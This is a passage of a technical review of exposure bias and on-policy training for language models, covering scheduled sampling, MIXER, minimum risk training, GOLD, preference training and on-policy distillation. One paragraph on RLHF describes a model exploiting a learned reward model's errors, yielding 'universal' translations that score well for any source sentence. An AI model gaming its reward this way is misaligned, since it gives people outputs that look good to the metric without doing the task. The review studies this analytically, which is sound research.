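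3. Over the course of training, ε falls from 1, which is teacher forcing, towards 0.

On image captions, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest. The gradual schedule mattered, since a model that always sampled its own context scored only 11.2. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing true words with random ones, unrelated to the model's own mistakes. That raised BLEU to 29.2, so about a fifth of the gain may have come from noise that reduced overfitting to the training captions.

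Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger but has no expert. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) give the example of the training text "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". An expert who saw the model's words would have ended the sentence.

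Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this flaw does not disappear with more data. The proof concerns texts of two symbols. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + ε · E₁[KL(P(x₂ | x₁) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁))] + (1 − ε) · E₂[KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁))]

where E₁ averages over first symbols from the data and E₂ over first symbols from the model. The last term contains P(x₂) and not P(x₂ | x₁), because the model's sampled first symbol has no connection with the text that supplies the target. That term is smallest when the model ignores the first symbol.

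Suppose the training set consists of "cats purr" and "dogs bark" in equal numbers. With ε = 0, the model samples "cats" half the time, whichever sentence it is training on. The target after "cats" is then equally likely to be "purr" or "bark", so the best model writes "cats bark" as often as "cats purr". With ε = ½, the best model still follows "cats" with "bark" a quarter of the time. A training method is consistent if it recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model. Teacher forcing is consistent, but scheduled sampling is consistent only if ε stays at 1. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a rival remedy, accepts this result.

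The example also bears on action–observation confounding. The model picked "cats" without knowing which sentence it was training on, so the word was an intervention, and training correctly teaches the model that the word carries no information about the rest of the recorded text. But the recording is fixed, whereas the expert in counterfactual teaching responds to what the model does. A model trained on the recording can therefore stop treating its own words as evidence only if it also stops continuing its own sentences coherently.

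Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well in practice because Bengio and colleagues stopped training long before the model reached this optimum. The method has not been reliable, though. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it scored below teacher forcing on two news datasets, with a BLEU of 12.1 against 15.4 on one of them. It is also awkward for transformers. Teacher forcing can process all positions of a text at once, but each sampled token depends on the ones before it, so *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the original method as inherently sequential.

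Huszár blamed the poor quality of generated text on the training objective rather than on exposure bias. Log-loss training minimises KL(P ‖ Q), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write. A model that can't match human text exactly therefore spreads its probability widely, including over nonsense. Minimising KL(Q ‖ P) instead penalises a model for writing what people would not. On his view, a model trained with log-loss would write badly even in contexts like those it saw in training.

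### MIXER and minimum risk training

Two other early methods dropped the log-loss and scored whole texts. The basic tool is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The model samples a text y for an input x, receives a reward r, and moves its parameters in the direction

(r − b) · ∇ log P(y | x)

where ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. Texts that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. The reward can be any number computed from the finished text, including BLEU.

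Started from random parameters, REINFORCE failed on every task that Ranzato and colleagues tried. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random model almost never writes anything that earns a reward. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model that can already write:

1. The model trains with log-loss.
2. For each text, log-loss training then covers all but the last two or three words. The model writes those itself, and REINFORCE updates it on the score of the whole text.
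3. After some passes through the data, the model takes over another two or three words, and so on until it writes the entire text.

The experiments compared MIXER with scheduled sampling and with a method that keeps the word-by-word loss but feeds the model a blend of its own most likely words. ROUGE-2 scored the headlines by counting how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output.

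| Method | Conditions on own output | Learns from a score for the whole text | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | No | No | 13.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | Yes | No | 12.2 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
| Blended feedback | Yes | No | 12.8 | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| MIXER | Yes | Yes | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

The comparison gives a rough idea of how much comes from exposing the model to its own output and how much from scoring the whole text. On translation, scheduled sampling achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without such a score. On headlines, both methods that only exposed the model to its own output did worse than plain log-loss, and results improved only when the score was added.

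That gain was specific to the score used in training. A headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the log-loss model's 8.2, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.3. If MIXER had mainly taught the model to cope with its own mistakes, training on either score should have improved both. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule for switching from the training text to the model's own output.

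REINFORCE as used in MIXER learns from one sample at a time. Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted from older translation systems, compares many. The risk is the model's expected loss:

risk = Σ P(y | x) · Δ(y)

where the sum covers all possible translations y, and Δ(y) is a loss such as minus the BLEU score. Suppose there are three possible translations with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

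Nobody can add up all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 for each sentence, added the human reference, and replaced P in the formula with

Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

where this sum covers only the sampled set. They set α to 0.005, which makes the candidates count almost equally. If the model finds one translation a million times as likely as another, its weight Q is only 7% higher.

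BLEU for Chinese–English translation rose by up to 7.2 points. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations blind. One preferred the new system's translation in 54% of cases and the old system's in 22%, and the other did so in 53% and 25%. For English–French and English–German, BLEU rose by about 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more partly because its data had four reference translations per sentence, which makes BLEU a better measure of quality.

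Later gains over stronger systems were smaller. Wang and Sennrich applied minimum risk training to a good transformer and raised BLEU by 0.5 on a standard German–English test. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concludes that reinforcement learning had produced gains in isolated experiments but rarely improved on strong recent systems, and it cites a case in which BLEU rose but people could not see an improvement. Wu, Tian and colleagues were more positive in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They set a record on one Chinese–English test, though they too describe the training as unstable.

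### GOLD: better long texts without the model's own contexts

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, argued that sampling from the model was more trouble than it was worth. Their method, GOLD, learns only from the reference texts. Its update is

Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) · G(s, a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the reference texts, s is the true context before it, π is the current model and G is a reward. Without the factors π and G, this would be ordinary log-loss training. The factor π gives more weight to tokens that the model already finds likely, down to a minimum weight. A reference token with probability 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. For G, the best version adds up the probabilities that a separate model, trained by log-loss, gives to this token and the next few.

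GOLD raised BLEU for writing questions about a passage from 14.2 to 16.1 and also improved summaries and translations. With models that started from BART, a pretrained transformer, raters preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of pairs and the log-loss model's in 28.5%. But perplexity on held-out text rose from 29 to 158 in the first question-writing experiment, because GOLD trains the model to concentrate on what it can write well rather than cover unusual phrasings.

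Raters also scored 736 questions of different lengths. Quality fell for the log-loss model once a question ran past about 14 words but stayed roughly level for GOLD. The log-loss model predicted late words about as well as early ones when the context was human-written, so late words were not simply harder to predict. Pang and He attribute the decline to exposure bias.

GOLD trains on the same contexts as teacher forcing, although Pang and He attribute its success to training on contexts from the model. An exact correction from reference texts to the model's own texts would multiply the probability ratios for all tokens so far. Pang and He keep only the ratio for the current token, because the full product made training unstable. This leaves out the ratios for earlier tokens, which would have corrected the contexts.

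A better explanation is that GOLD makes the first mistake rarer. A model that no longer gives probability to things it writes badly stays longer in contexts like those in its training data, so it has less need to recover. GOLD's results under random sampling fit this explanation. When each word was sampled from the model's 20 most likely, the log-loss model's BLEU on questions fell from 14.1 to 10.1, while GOLD's fell only from 16.1 to 15.4. A method can therefore remove the symptoms of exposure bias without giving the model any practice on its own output, so a model whose text stays good as it gets longer has not necessarily had such practice.

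### Did the reward matter?

Reinforcement learning may also have worked by making already likely outputs more likely. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by replacing the BLEU reward in REINFORCE with a constant. Every sampled translation got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing about quality from it. BLEU still improved about as much as with the real reward.

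On average, a constant reward should change nothing. The reason is the one behind the SPIN result, that the model's probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ P(y | x) · ∇ log P(y | x) = Σ ∇ P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

In practice, training uses a few samples at a time, and each update raises the probability of the sampled text, which is mostly text the model already considered likely. Choshen and colleagues found that the distribution became more peaked, with more of the probability on the top few words. A translation model normally outputs something close to its most probable text, so a more peaked distribution can raise BLEU by itself.

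They also found that when the model did not already rank the correct word near the top, reinforcement learning rarely moved it there. Such a word seldom appears in a sample, so it seldom earns a reward. They also proved that minimum risk training with a small sample of translations does not minimise the true expected loss, because rescaling the probabilities within the sample changes the objective.

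The constant-reward result doesn't apply to minimum risk training, because the weights Q add up to 1 within each sample. If every translation has the same loss c, the estimated risk is c whatever the model does, so every update is zero. Minimum risk training can still sharpen the distribution if better translations also tend to be more likely, but only through differences in the score. The drop in hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich found therefore can't come from the kind of sharpening that a constant reward produces.

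Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the tests under a wider range of settings. They varied how much the model explored when sampling during training and rescaled the rewards. With a reward centred on zero, translations that score below average lose probability, so training no longer reinforces a text merely because the model produced it. They also adapted translation models from one domain to another, which leaves more to learn than further training in a domain the model already knows. Both exploration and reward scaling mattered, and the gains did not simply track how peaked the distribution became.

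The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues showed that a rise in BLEU after reinforcement learning is not evidence that the model learned from the reward, so experiments need a constant-reward control. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a model can learn from the reward when it samples widely enough and is penalized for bad samples. Neither result supports the idea that practice on its own output is enough for a model. The constant-reward model had as much practice as any other, and it gained a sharper distribution.

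### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF also samples answers and scores each one as a whole, but it starts from a far better model. MIXER needed a careful schedule because its log-loss model had seen only about 150,000 to 180,000 sentence pairs for translation or headlines. A pretrained model that has been through SFT gives good answers a reasonable probability for many prompts, so some samples are worth rewarding. This weakens the objection that reinforcement learning only promotes outputs that were already likely, although the objection still holds for answers the starting model almost never writes.

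With a constant reward, the best RLHF model is the reference model, so the KL penalty makes any sharpening by chance count as a loss. Maximising the RLHF objective also amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best model. This is the direction of KL divergence that Huszár recommended, and it penalises a model for what it writes and not for what it leaves out. An RLHF model may therefore write more reliable long answers than its SFT version because, as with GOLD, it avoids risky continuations, without having become any better at recovering from mistakes.

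BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with one or a few references, so they give a low score to a good answer that is worded differently. A learned reward model can score any answer, but training can exploit its errors. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to optimize BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and found "universal" translations that score well whatever the source sentence is. A chat model that has learned such an answer writes it fluently at any length, so it would pass every test of exposure bias described so far.

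Pang and He made an early comparison between GOLD and RLHF. On news summaries, a model that an OpenAI team had trained on human preferences improved ROUGE-2 by 0.62 over its log-loss starting point, while GOLD improved it by 0.71. They took this as a sign that on-policy training adds little. But the comparison is unfair to RLHF, because ROUGE-2 measures overlap with a reference summary, and the OpenAI model was trained to produce summaries that people prefer.

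None of these experiments tested whether a model treats its own words as evidence. A translation model receives the whole source sentence and a captioning model receives the picture, so little of what the human writers knew is hidden from either. Headline generation is the exception, because Ranzato and colleagues gave their model only the first sentence of each article, while the headline writers knew the whole story. One article opened with a Chinese official denying a delay in mobile phone licences, but its headline announced equal access for foreign operators, which the first sentence didn't mention. A model trained on such pairs learns to state facts it can't infer from its input, and its ROUGE-2 score rises whenever a guess matches the real headline.

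## Experiments that train current models on their own outputs

Early experiments with sequence-level training often changed the text, the loss and the reward together. Experiments with current models have come closer to changing only the source of the training text. In preference training, researchers can use the same human judgements to train two copies of a model, but let only one copy learn from its own answers. In distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model, they can keep the same teacher and train the student on text it generates itself. Training on the model's own text has usually done better in these comparisons, but reduced exposure bias is rarely the only possible explanation.

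### Stored answers against fresh ones

A year before Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar comparison on four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

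Both arms used IPO, a relative of DPO. IPO pulls the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer towards a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens. The offline arm trained on the stored pairs. In the online arm, the current model wrote two answers, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs picked the better one. Both arms therefore relied on the same human judgements.

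Tang and colleagues compared the arms at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a model that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. They used a separate preference model to measure each arm's win rate against a fixed baseline. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The online arm generally did better at a given divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. If anything, the design favoured the offline arm, which pooled results from many training settings while the online arm used one.

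Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the more varied answers in the online arm nor the possibly mediocre quality of the stored answers convincingly accounted for it. The gap also persisted with a loss closer to SFT and with larger models.

The offline models were better than the online ones at telling which of two stored answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Exposure bias predicts that a model will do well on stored text and badly on its own, but this result could also arise because ranking answers is easier than writing good ones. Suppose that training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 0.010 to 0.008 and that of the rejected answer from 0.010 to 0.001. The model now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but 0.011 of its probability has moved to answers that nobody has compared, and these could be worse than both.

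Offline training did improve when the data came from a source close to the starting model. This supports training on text like the model's own, which could help in two ways. The model may practice continuing from its own words. Or the comparisons may be more relevant, since a model gains little from learning which of two answers is better if it would never write either. The second benefit would exist even if every answer were one word long, leaving the model no earlier words of its own to continue from.

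Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated on-policy sampling from another feature that often accompanies it, which is pushing down the probability of bad answers:

| Method | Samples from the current model | Pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (the usual RLHF algorithm) and REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO and IPO on stored pairs | No | Yes |
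| SFT on the model's own best-scoring answers | Yes | No |
| SFT on the preferred answer of each stored pair | No | No |

In tests ranging from toy problems to full chat datasets, methods with either feature tended to beat methods with neither, and combining the two improved results further. Both features mattered most when the starting model seldom wrote high-reward answers. When the model was already likely to write good answers, SFT on stored text could be enough.

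Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence, the distinction Huszár drew in 2015. SFT pushes up the probability of every good answer in the data. On-policy reinforcement learning and some forms of contrastive training concentrate on a subset of good answers, which moves probability onto them faster. The mathematical analysis covers a single choice from a list of options. The advantage appears even in this setting, where exposure bias cannot arise because the model makes no earlier choices. The account also explains why DPO gets part of the benefit without training the model in contexts it generated itself. The preference experiments therefore give good reason to train on fresh answers, but little evidence that exposure bias is the reason.

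### On-policy distillation

Distillation allows a closer test because a teacher model can supply probabilities for the next token after any text at all. If a student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so", the teacher can still say how likely it finds each possible continuation. Ordinary distillation asks for these probabilities along texts the student did not write, typically the teacher's:

E over stored texts y of Σ KL(π_T(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

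Here π_T is the teacher, π the student, y_<t the text before token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. The method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) moves the average to texts that the student has just written:

E over the student's own texts y of Σ D(π_T(· | x, y_<t), π(· | x, y_<t))

where D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. This resembles DAgger, with the teacher in the role of the expert and a target at every token.

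In practice, D is often the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π_T), so switching to the student's text also changes the loss. Comparing the two distributions over the whole vocabulary also takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with an approach that needs less compute, which estimates the divergence from only the token the student wrote, as log(π(yₜ)/π_T(yₜ)). On average this equals the full divergence, but single tokens can dominate it. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.5, the estimate is 0.18. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher one in a million, it is 13.

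#### A matched comparison

The closest thing to a controlled test of on-policy distillation is in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the weights of several small models from 16 bits each to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits, which initially destroyed the models' ability to solve mathematics problems. Ordinary distillation, usually with the uncompressed model as teacher, restored most of their performance on multiple-choice questions but only about a third on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

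The compressed models typically failed by repeating themselves. On a sample of MATH-500, 70% of one compressed model's answers ended in a repeated run of eight words, compared with 12% for the uncompressed version. The compressed model also hit the token limit before finishing 95% of its answers. The problem was worse on tasks with longer answers, which is consistent with exposure bias, although those tasks are also harder.

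Chen and colleagues next gave two copies of each distilled model the same further training, in number of steps, problems and samples per step. One copy continued with teacher forcing on answers by the same teacher. The other wrote its own answers and received the teacher's probabilities for them. The percentages of MATH-500 problems solved were:

| Model and bits per weight | Before | More teacher forcing | On-policy | Uncompressed |
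|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2.79 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 24.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.88 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.79 | 20.6 | 23.2 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.88 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 24.2 | 54.4 |

On-policy training raised scores by about 17 points on average, and teacher forcing raised them by about 5. The on-policy copy also did better in every setting on three other tests of mathematics and programming. Doubling or tripling the amount of teacher forcing on the mathematics problems added essentially nothing, so the difference was not just due to too little training.

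The on-policy copy had two more advantages: it received a reward when a program confirmed its final answer, and it used the reversed KL divergence. After on-policy training, the share of MATH-500 answers ending in a loop fell from 70% to 17%. The reward alone could account for much of this change. Answers that loop until they hit the length limit earn no reward because they never reach a solution, so reinforcement learning would discourage them even without a teacher.

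The training also seems to have done more than repair the damage from compression. The 0.6-billion-parameter model at 2.79 bits, taught by the larger 1.7-billion-parameter model, ended with 43.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Its uncompressed version scored 41.6%, so the student must have learned some arithmetic as well as how to avoid compounding its own errors. Isolating the effect of contexts would require dropping the reward and using the same divergence in both arms.

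Results on much smaller models suggest that this effect can be modest. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters to follow instructions and scored it by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Ordinary distillation scored 17.2 on average over five tests. Reversing the KL divergence while keeping the stored text raised this to 17.6. The method of *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, which trains on the student's own text, scored 17.5. MiniLLM, an on-policy method that also rewards the student for whole texts to which the teacher assigns high probability, reached 21.3. Both on-policy methods used the student's own contexts, so contexts alone do not explain why MiniLLM gained about four points over ordinary distillation while the other method gained only 0.3.

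### Measuring exposure bias directly

Accuracy and ROUGE can rise for many reasons, so some recent studies measure exposure bias directly. Dhakal and colleagues used the excess-error formula of Arora and colleagues, with the teacher as the expert. This avoids the difference in training data that made the original measurement hard to interpret. Their method, DistillLens, turns the student's intermediate layers into provisional predictions of the next token and trains them to match the teacher's. Although DistillLens uses only stored text, its students had clearly less excess error than students of ordinary distillation over a range of output lengths. They scored 21.1 on the ROUGE-L tests, almost the same as MiniLLM.

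Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, subtract where Arora and colleagues divide:

exposure bias = error on the student's own contexts − error on the teacher's contexts

where the error is the average divergence from the teacher's probabilities. They used this to explain a puzzle. A student can learn from the teacher's full distribution over next tokens (a soft label) or from one token sampled from it (a hard label). Soft labels contain more information, but a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 7-billion one, soft labels gave an average score of 51.9 on four reasoning tests, hard labels 52.5 and a fixed mixture 53.6.

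The mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but the student's error on text it had written still fell, so a drop in exposure bias must have more than made up for the worse match. To explain this, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues consider a writer that follows the teacher except at one context s, where it always writes the token a. The sensitivity κ(a | s) is the resulting rise in the student's average error, divided by how often the teacher reaches s. Many tokens have high sensitivity at a "bridge", such as a point in a derivation where writing a minus sign instead of a plus ruins the rest. At a "garden", the choice of token matters little, as between "great" and "excellent".

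They prove that exposure bias is at most the average, over the teacher's contexts, of

Σ κ(a | s) · |π(a | s) − π_T(a | s)| + C · (Σ |π(a | s) − π_T(a | s)|)²

where both sums run over all tokens a and C is a constant. A small mismatch therefore matters in proportion to the sensitivity of the token it affects. Hard labels sharpen the student's distribution, which keeps it on the bridges, and soft labels preserve variety in the gardens.

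Sharpening a model's distribution can therefore be the way exposure bias falls, as with GOLD, so sharper distributions and less exposure bias are not always rival explanations. But the sharpening has to be selective. Changing the temperature, which sharpens or flattens every prediction, did not consistently match the mixture.

The fixed mixture also scored 1.4% higher on average than on-policy distillation, using about a tenth of the training resources and without training the student on its own output. Adding hard labels improved on-policy distillation too.

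Subtracting has the disadvantage that the measure also falls when the student gets worse on the teacher's text. Suppose a change in training raises the error on the teacher's contexts from 0.30 to 0.33 and lowers the error on the student's own contexts from 0.50 to 0.45. Exposure bias drops from 0.20 to 0.12, a fall of 40%, while the error in actual use drops by only 10%. Excess error has the same disadvantage because it divides by the error on the expert's text.

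Both studies measured distilled students. Neither applied its metric to the same model before and after RLHF, which would be the most direct test of whether RLHF reduces exposure bias. The metrics are hard to transfer because they require an expert whose probabilities the model is trained to match. The best RLHF model would be hard to use as the expert, because its formula gives probabilities for whole answers, and computing next-token probabilities from it would require averaging over every possible completion. If the SFT model were the expert, the metric would count every intended change in behaviour as an error. The test He and colleagues ran with real and model-written openings would transfer more easily, because it requires a way to score text but no expert distribution.

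### When the teacher meets the student's mistakes

DAgger assumes an expert who can name the right action in any situation. A teacher model is not guaranteed to do this. It has learned to continue text, and a student's half-finished, partly wrong solution may be unlike anything in its training data. It may also assign high probability to continuations that build on the student's mistakes.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias and offer two observations as evidence. The teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. The teacher's predictions after student-written text also diverge further from its predictions after its own text as the texts get longer.

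Neither observation shows that the teacher's guidance is bad. The first holds for any two different models, because the average of log π − log π_T over text from π is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The second holds even for two correct solutions to the same problem, which will have different next words at the five-hundredth token.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has stronger evidence. In its main test, the teacher tried to complete the student's unfinished solutions. When the student had written only a short opening, the teacher reached the right answer much more often than the student did. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's. A teacher that can no longer solve the problem from the student's partial solution gives poor guidance on the next step.

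The same work then trained on only part of each answer, using a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. Training on the first 30% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% taught the student very little. This counts against the idea that on-policy distillation works by teaching recovery. By the last third of an answer, a student has already made most of its mistakes, so practice there should be especially useful. The teacher's decline could explain the result, since the student may be able to learn recovery but lack a teacher that can demonstrate it. But the gains came from early text, as one would expect if the training mainly makes the first serious mistake rarer.

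Giving late guidance less weight, on the premise that it is unreliable, improved results slightly. On the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, ordinary on-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 21.4% to 48.0%. A version that reduced each token's weight according to how far the two models had already disagreed reached 49.7%.

Xing and colleagues looked at single tokens instead of positions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics and tried different ways to handle tokens that the teacher considered far less likely than the student did:

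| Treatment of these tokens | Average score on three competitions |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 41.3 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.8 |
| Limit the size of the penalty | 47.9 |
| Leave them out of training | 47.7 |
| Train towards the teacher's own likeliest tokens | 49.0 |

Ignoring the largest disagreements between student and teacher worked better than learning from them in the usual way, which only penalizes the student's token. The best treatment in the table trains the student on what the teacher would have written at that point, as DAgger does with its expert. Every version used the student's own contexts, so the differences between versions must come from the quality of the training signal.

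### Learning to correct mistakes

A model can also learn to recover from errors by practising explicit corrections. The simplest method is SFT on stored examples in which a wrong attempt is followed by a right one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this worked poorly, partly because the stored examples correct the mistakes of whichever model produced them, while the trained model makes different ones. This distribution mismatch is a form of exposure bias at the level of whole attempts. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts avoids it because the model practises correcting the mistakes it currently makes.

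The case for exposure bias is stronger here than in preference training, because the failure of SFT had to do with whose mistakes the model saw. But reinforcement learning also rewards the model for a correct answer instead of giving it an example to copy, and that reward encourages it to use its first attempt. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* that a model under SFT can learn to predict the corrected answer from the question alone and ignore the first attempt. This problem would come from the training signal, and it could occur even if the model had written every first attempt itself.

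Choi and colleagues start from the view that models fine-tuned with human feedback still struggle to recover from their own errors, and they name exposure bias as the cause. Their remedy teaches revision from ordinary preference pairs. A revision model π′ reads a question x and a draft y, and should satisfy

P(people prefer z to y) = ½ + β · [log(π′(z | y, x) / π_ref(z | y, x)) − log(π′(y | y, x) / π_ref(y | y, x))]

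for any other answer z. If people are indifferent, training leaves the odds between rewriting the draft as z and repeating it where the reference model had them. If 90% of people prefer z and β is 0.1, the difference in brackets has to be 4, so training multiplies the odds in favour of z by e⁴, or about 55.

They trained a model in this way on summaries of online posts and tested it on news articles. After five rounds of revision, an AI judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 90% of the time, 15 points more often than it preferred DPO's. On hard chat prompts, the method was 4 points ahead of DPO before any revision and 6 points ahead after one, so most of its lead on these prompts can't come from revising. The drafts used in training were stored answers, not the model's latest mistakes, so if the method reduces exposure bias, it does so without on-policy data.

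Wang, Yan and colleagues combine stored corrections with the student's own errors in a method called MOTAB:

1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher rates each step by the average probability it gives to the tokens.
2. When a rating falls below a threshold, the student stops. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain.
3. The program goes back to the point where the ratings dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it.
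4. The training example consists of everything the student wrote, mistakes included, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation.

Because step 3 goes back, the teacher doesn't have to continue from the student's bad contexts, but the student still sees them in step 4. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way with a 32-billion-parameter teacher solved the 2024 AIME problems in 34.2% of single attempts, compared with 21.3% after SFT on the teacher's solutions. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the flawed steps from the examples, so that each went straight from the student's sound steps to the teacher's continuation, the student still solved 32.1%. Practice at correcting visible mistakes therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 13-point improvement over SFT.

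In a separate comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 33.8% of attempts after training with MOTAB, 32.9% after on-policy distillation and 18.8% after SFT. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, MOTAB's lead over on-policy distillation is two attempts out of 240. MOTAB collects the student's text once, before training, so the student got about the same benefit without fresh samples of its latest output.

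## Experiments in which the learner lacks information its teacher has

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher and student read the same prompt, so those experiments mostly provide evidence about exposure bias. Testing for action–observation confounding requires withholding information from the learner that the source of its training text had. Douglas and colleagues did this with a very small model and a simulated padlock. Experiments with larger models show a worked solution to the teacher but not to the student.

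### A padlock with a partly secret code

The padlock has 15 two-way switches and opens when they match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten bits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five change at random. The experts know all 15 bits, so they flip each wrong switch once and need at most 15 moves. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on recordings of the experts' games, which list the starting positions, the flips and a success marker at the end. The model can learn the ten fixed bits but not the other five.

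They explain the resulting error with a smaller lock that has three unknown bits. Suppose the three switches start at 000 and the model flips them one after another, passing through 100 and 110 to reach 111. It has tried four of the eight possible codes, so the lock has opened by then in half of all games. But the model predicts success with near certainty, because an expert flips all three switches only when the code is 111. Exposure bias can't explain this error, since the expert recordings contain the same sequence of flips.

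For fine-tuning, the model played the game itself. Douglas and colleagues marked each attempt as a success or a failure according to the actual outcome, and trained the model on the results. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock has opened and the true probability.

| Training data | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
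| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random attempts only | not reported | 0.05% |

If the true chance of success is one in four, a model that is certain of success has a divergence of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A divergence of 0.177 would correspond to a prediction of about 53%. By this measure, the delusion shrank a great deal but did not disappear.

The success rate barely moved because fine-tuning did not reveal the code. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once passes through 6 of the 32 possible settings. That opens the lock about 19% of the time, slightly more often than either model did. A player who kept flipping could try all 32 settings and always open the lock without knowing the code. But the fine-tuning data consisted of the model's own attempts, which presumably included few long searches.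 Fine-tuning therefore taught the model that its attempts often fail, but not how to make better ones.

The result agrees with Douglas and colleagues' theorem about retraining on real outcomes, but it doesn't show that the attempts had to be the model's own. In theory, correctly labelled attempts by any player who didn't know the code would work as well, because that player's flips carry no information about the code either. The delusion measure for the model trained on random attempts could have tested this, but it is missing.

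### Tic-tac-toe

In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues looked for predictor-policy incoherence, the flaw in which a model chooses its present move as if a weaker player would make the later ones. They trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, each labelled with its outcome. To make it play well, they prompted it with the label for a win. It played against an opponent that moved at random, and they fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5.

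| | Score, playing first | Incoherence, playing first | Score, playing second | Incoherence, playing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 4.48 | 0.62 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 4.63 | 0.68 | 5.68 |

The scores rose even in games where the model played second, although it had played first in all the fine-tuning games. Incoherence fell after one round and rose again after the next. The later rise is consistent with the theory, in which incoherence is guaranteed to vanish only in the limit of many rounds. But the results are weak evidence for the theory, since a model that trains on its own games could improve for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't test for auto-suggestive delusions, because both players can see the whole board.

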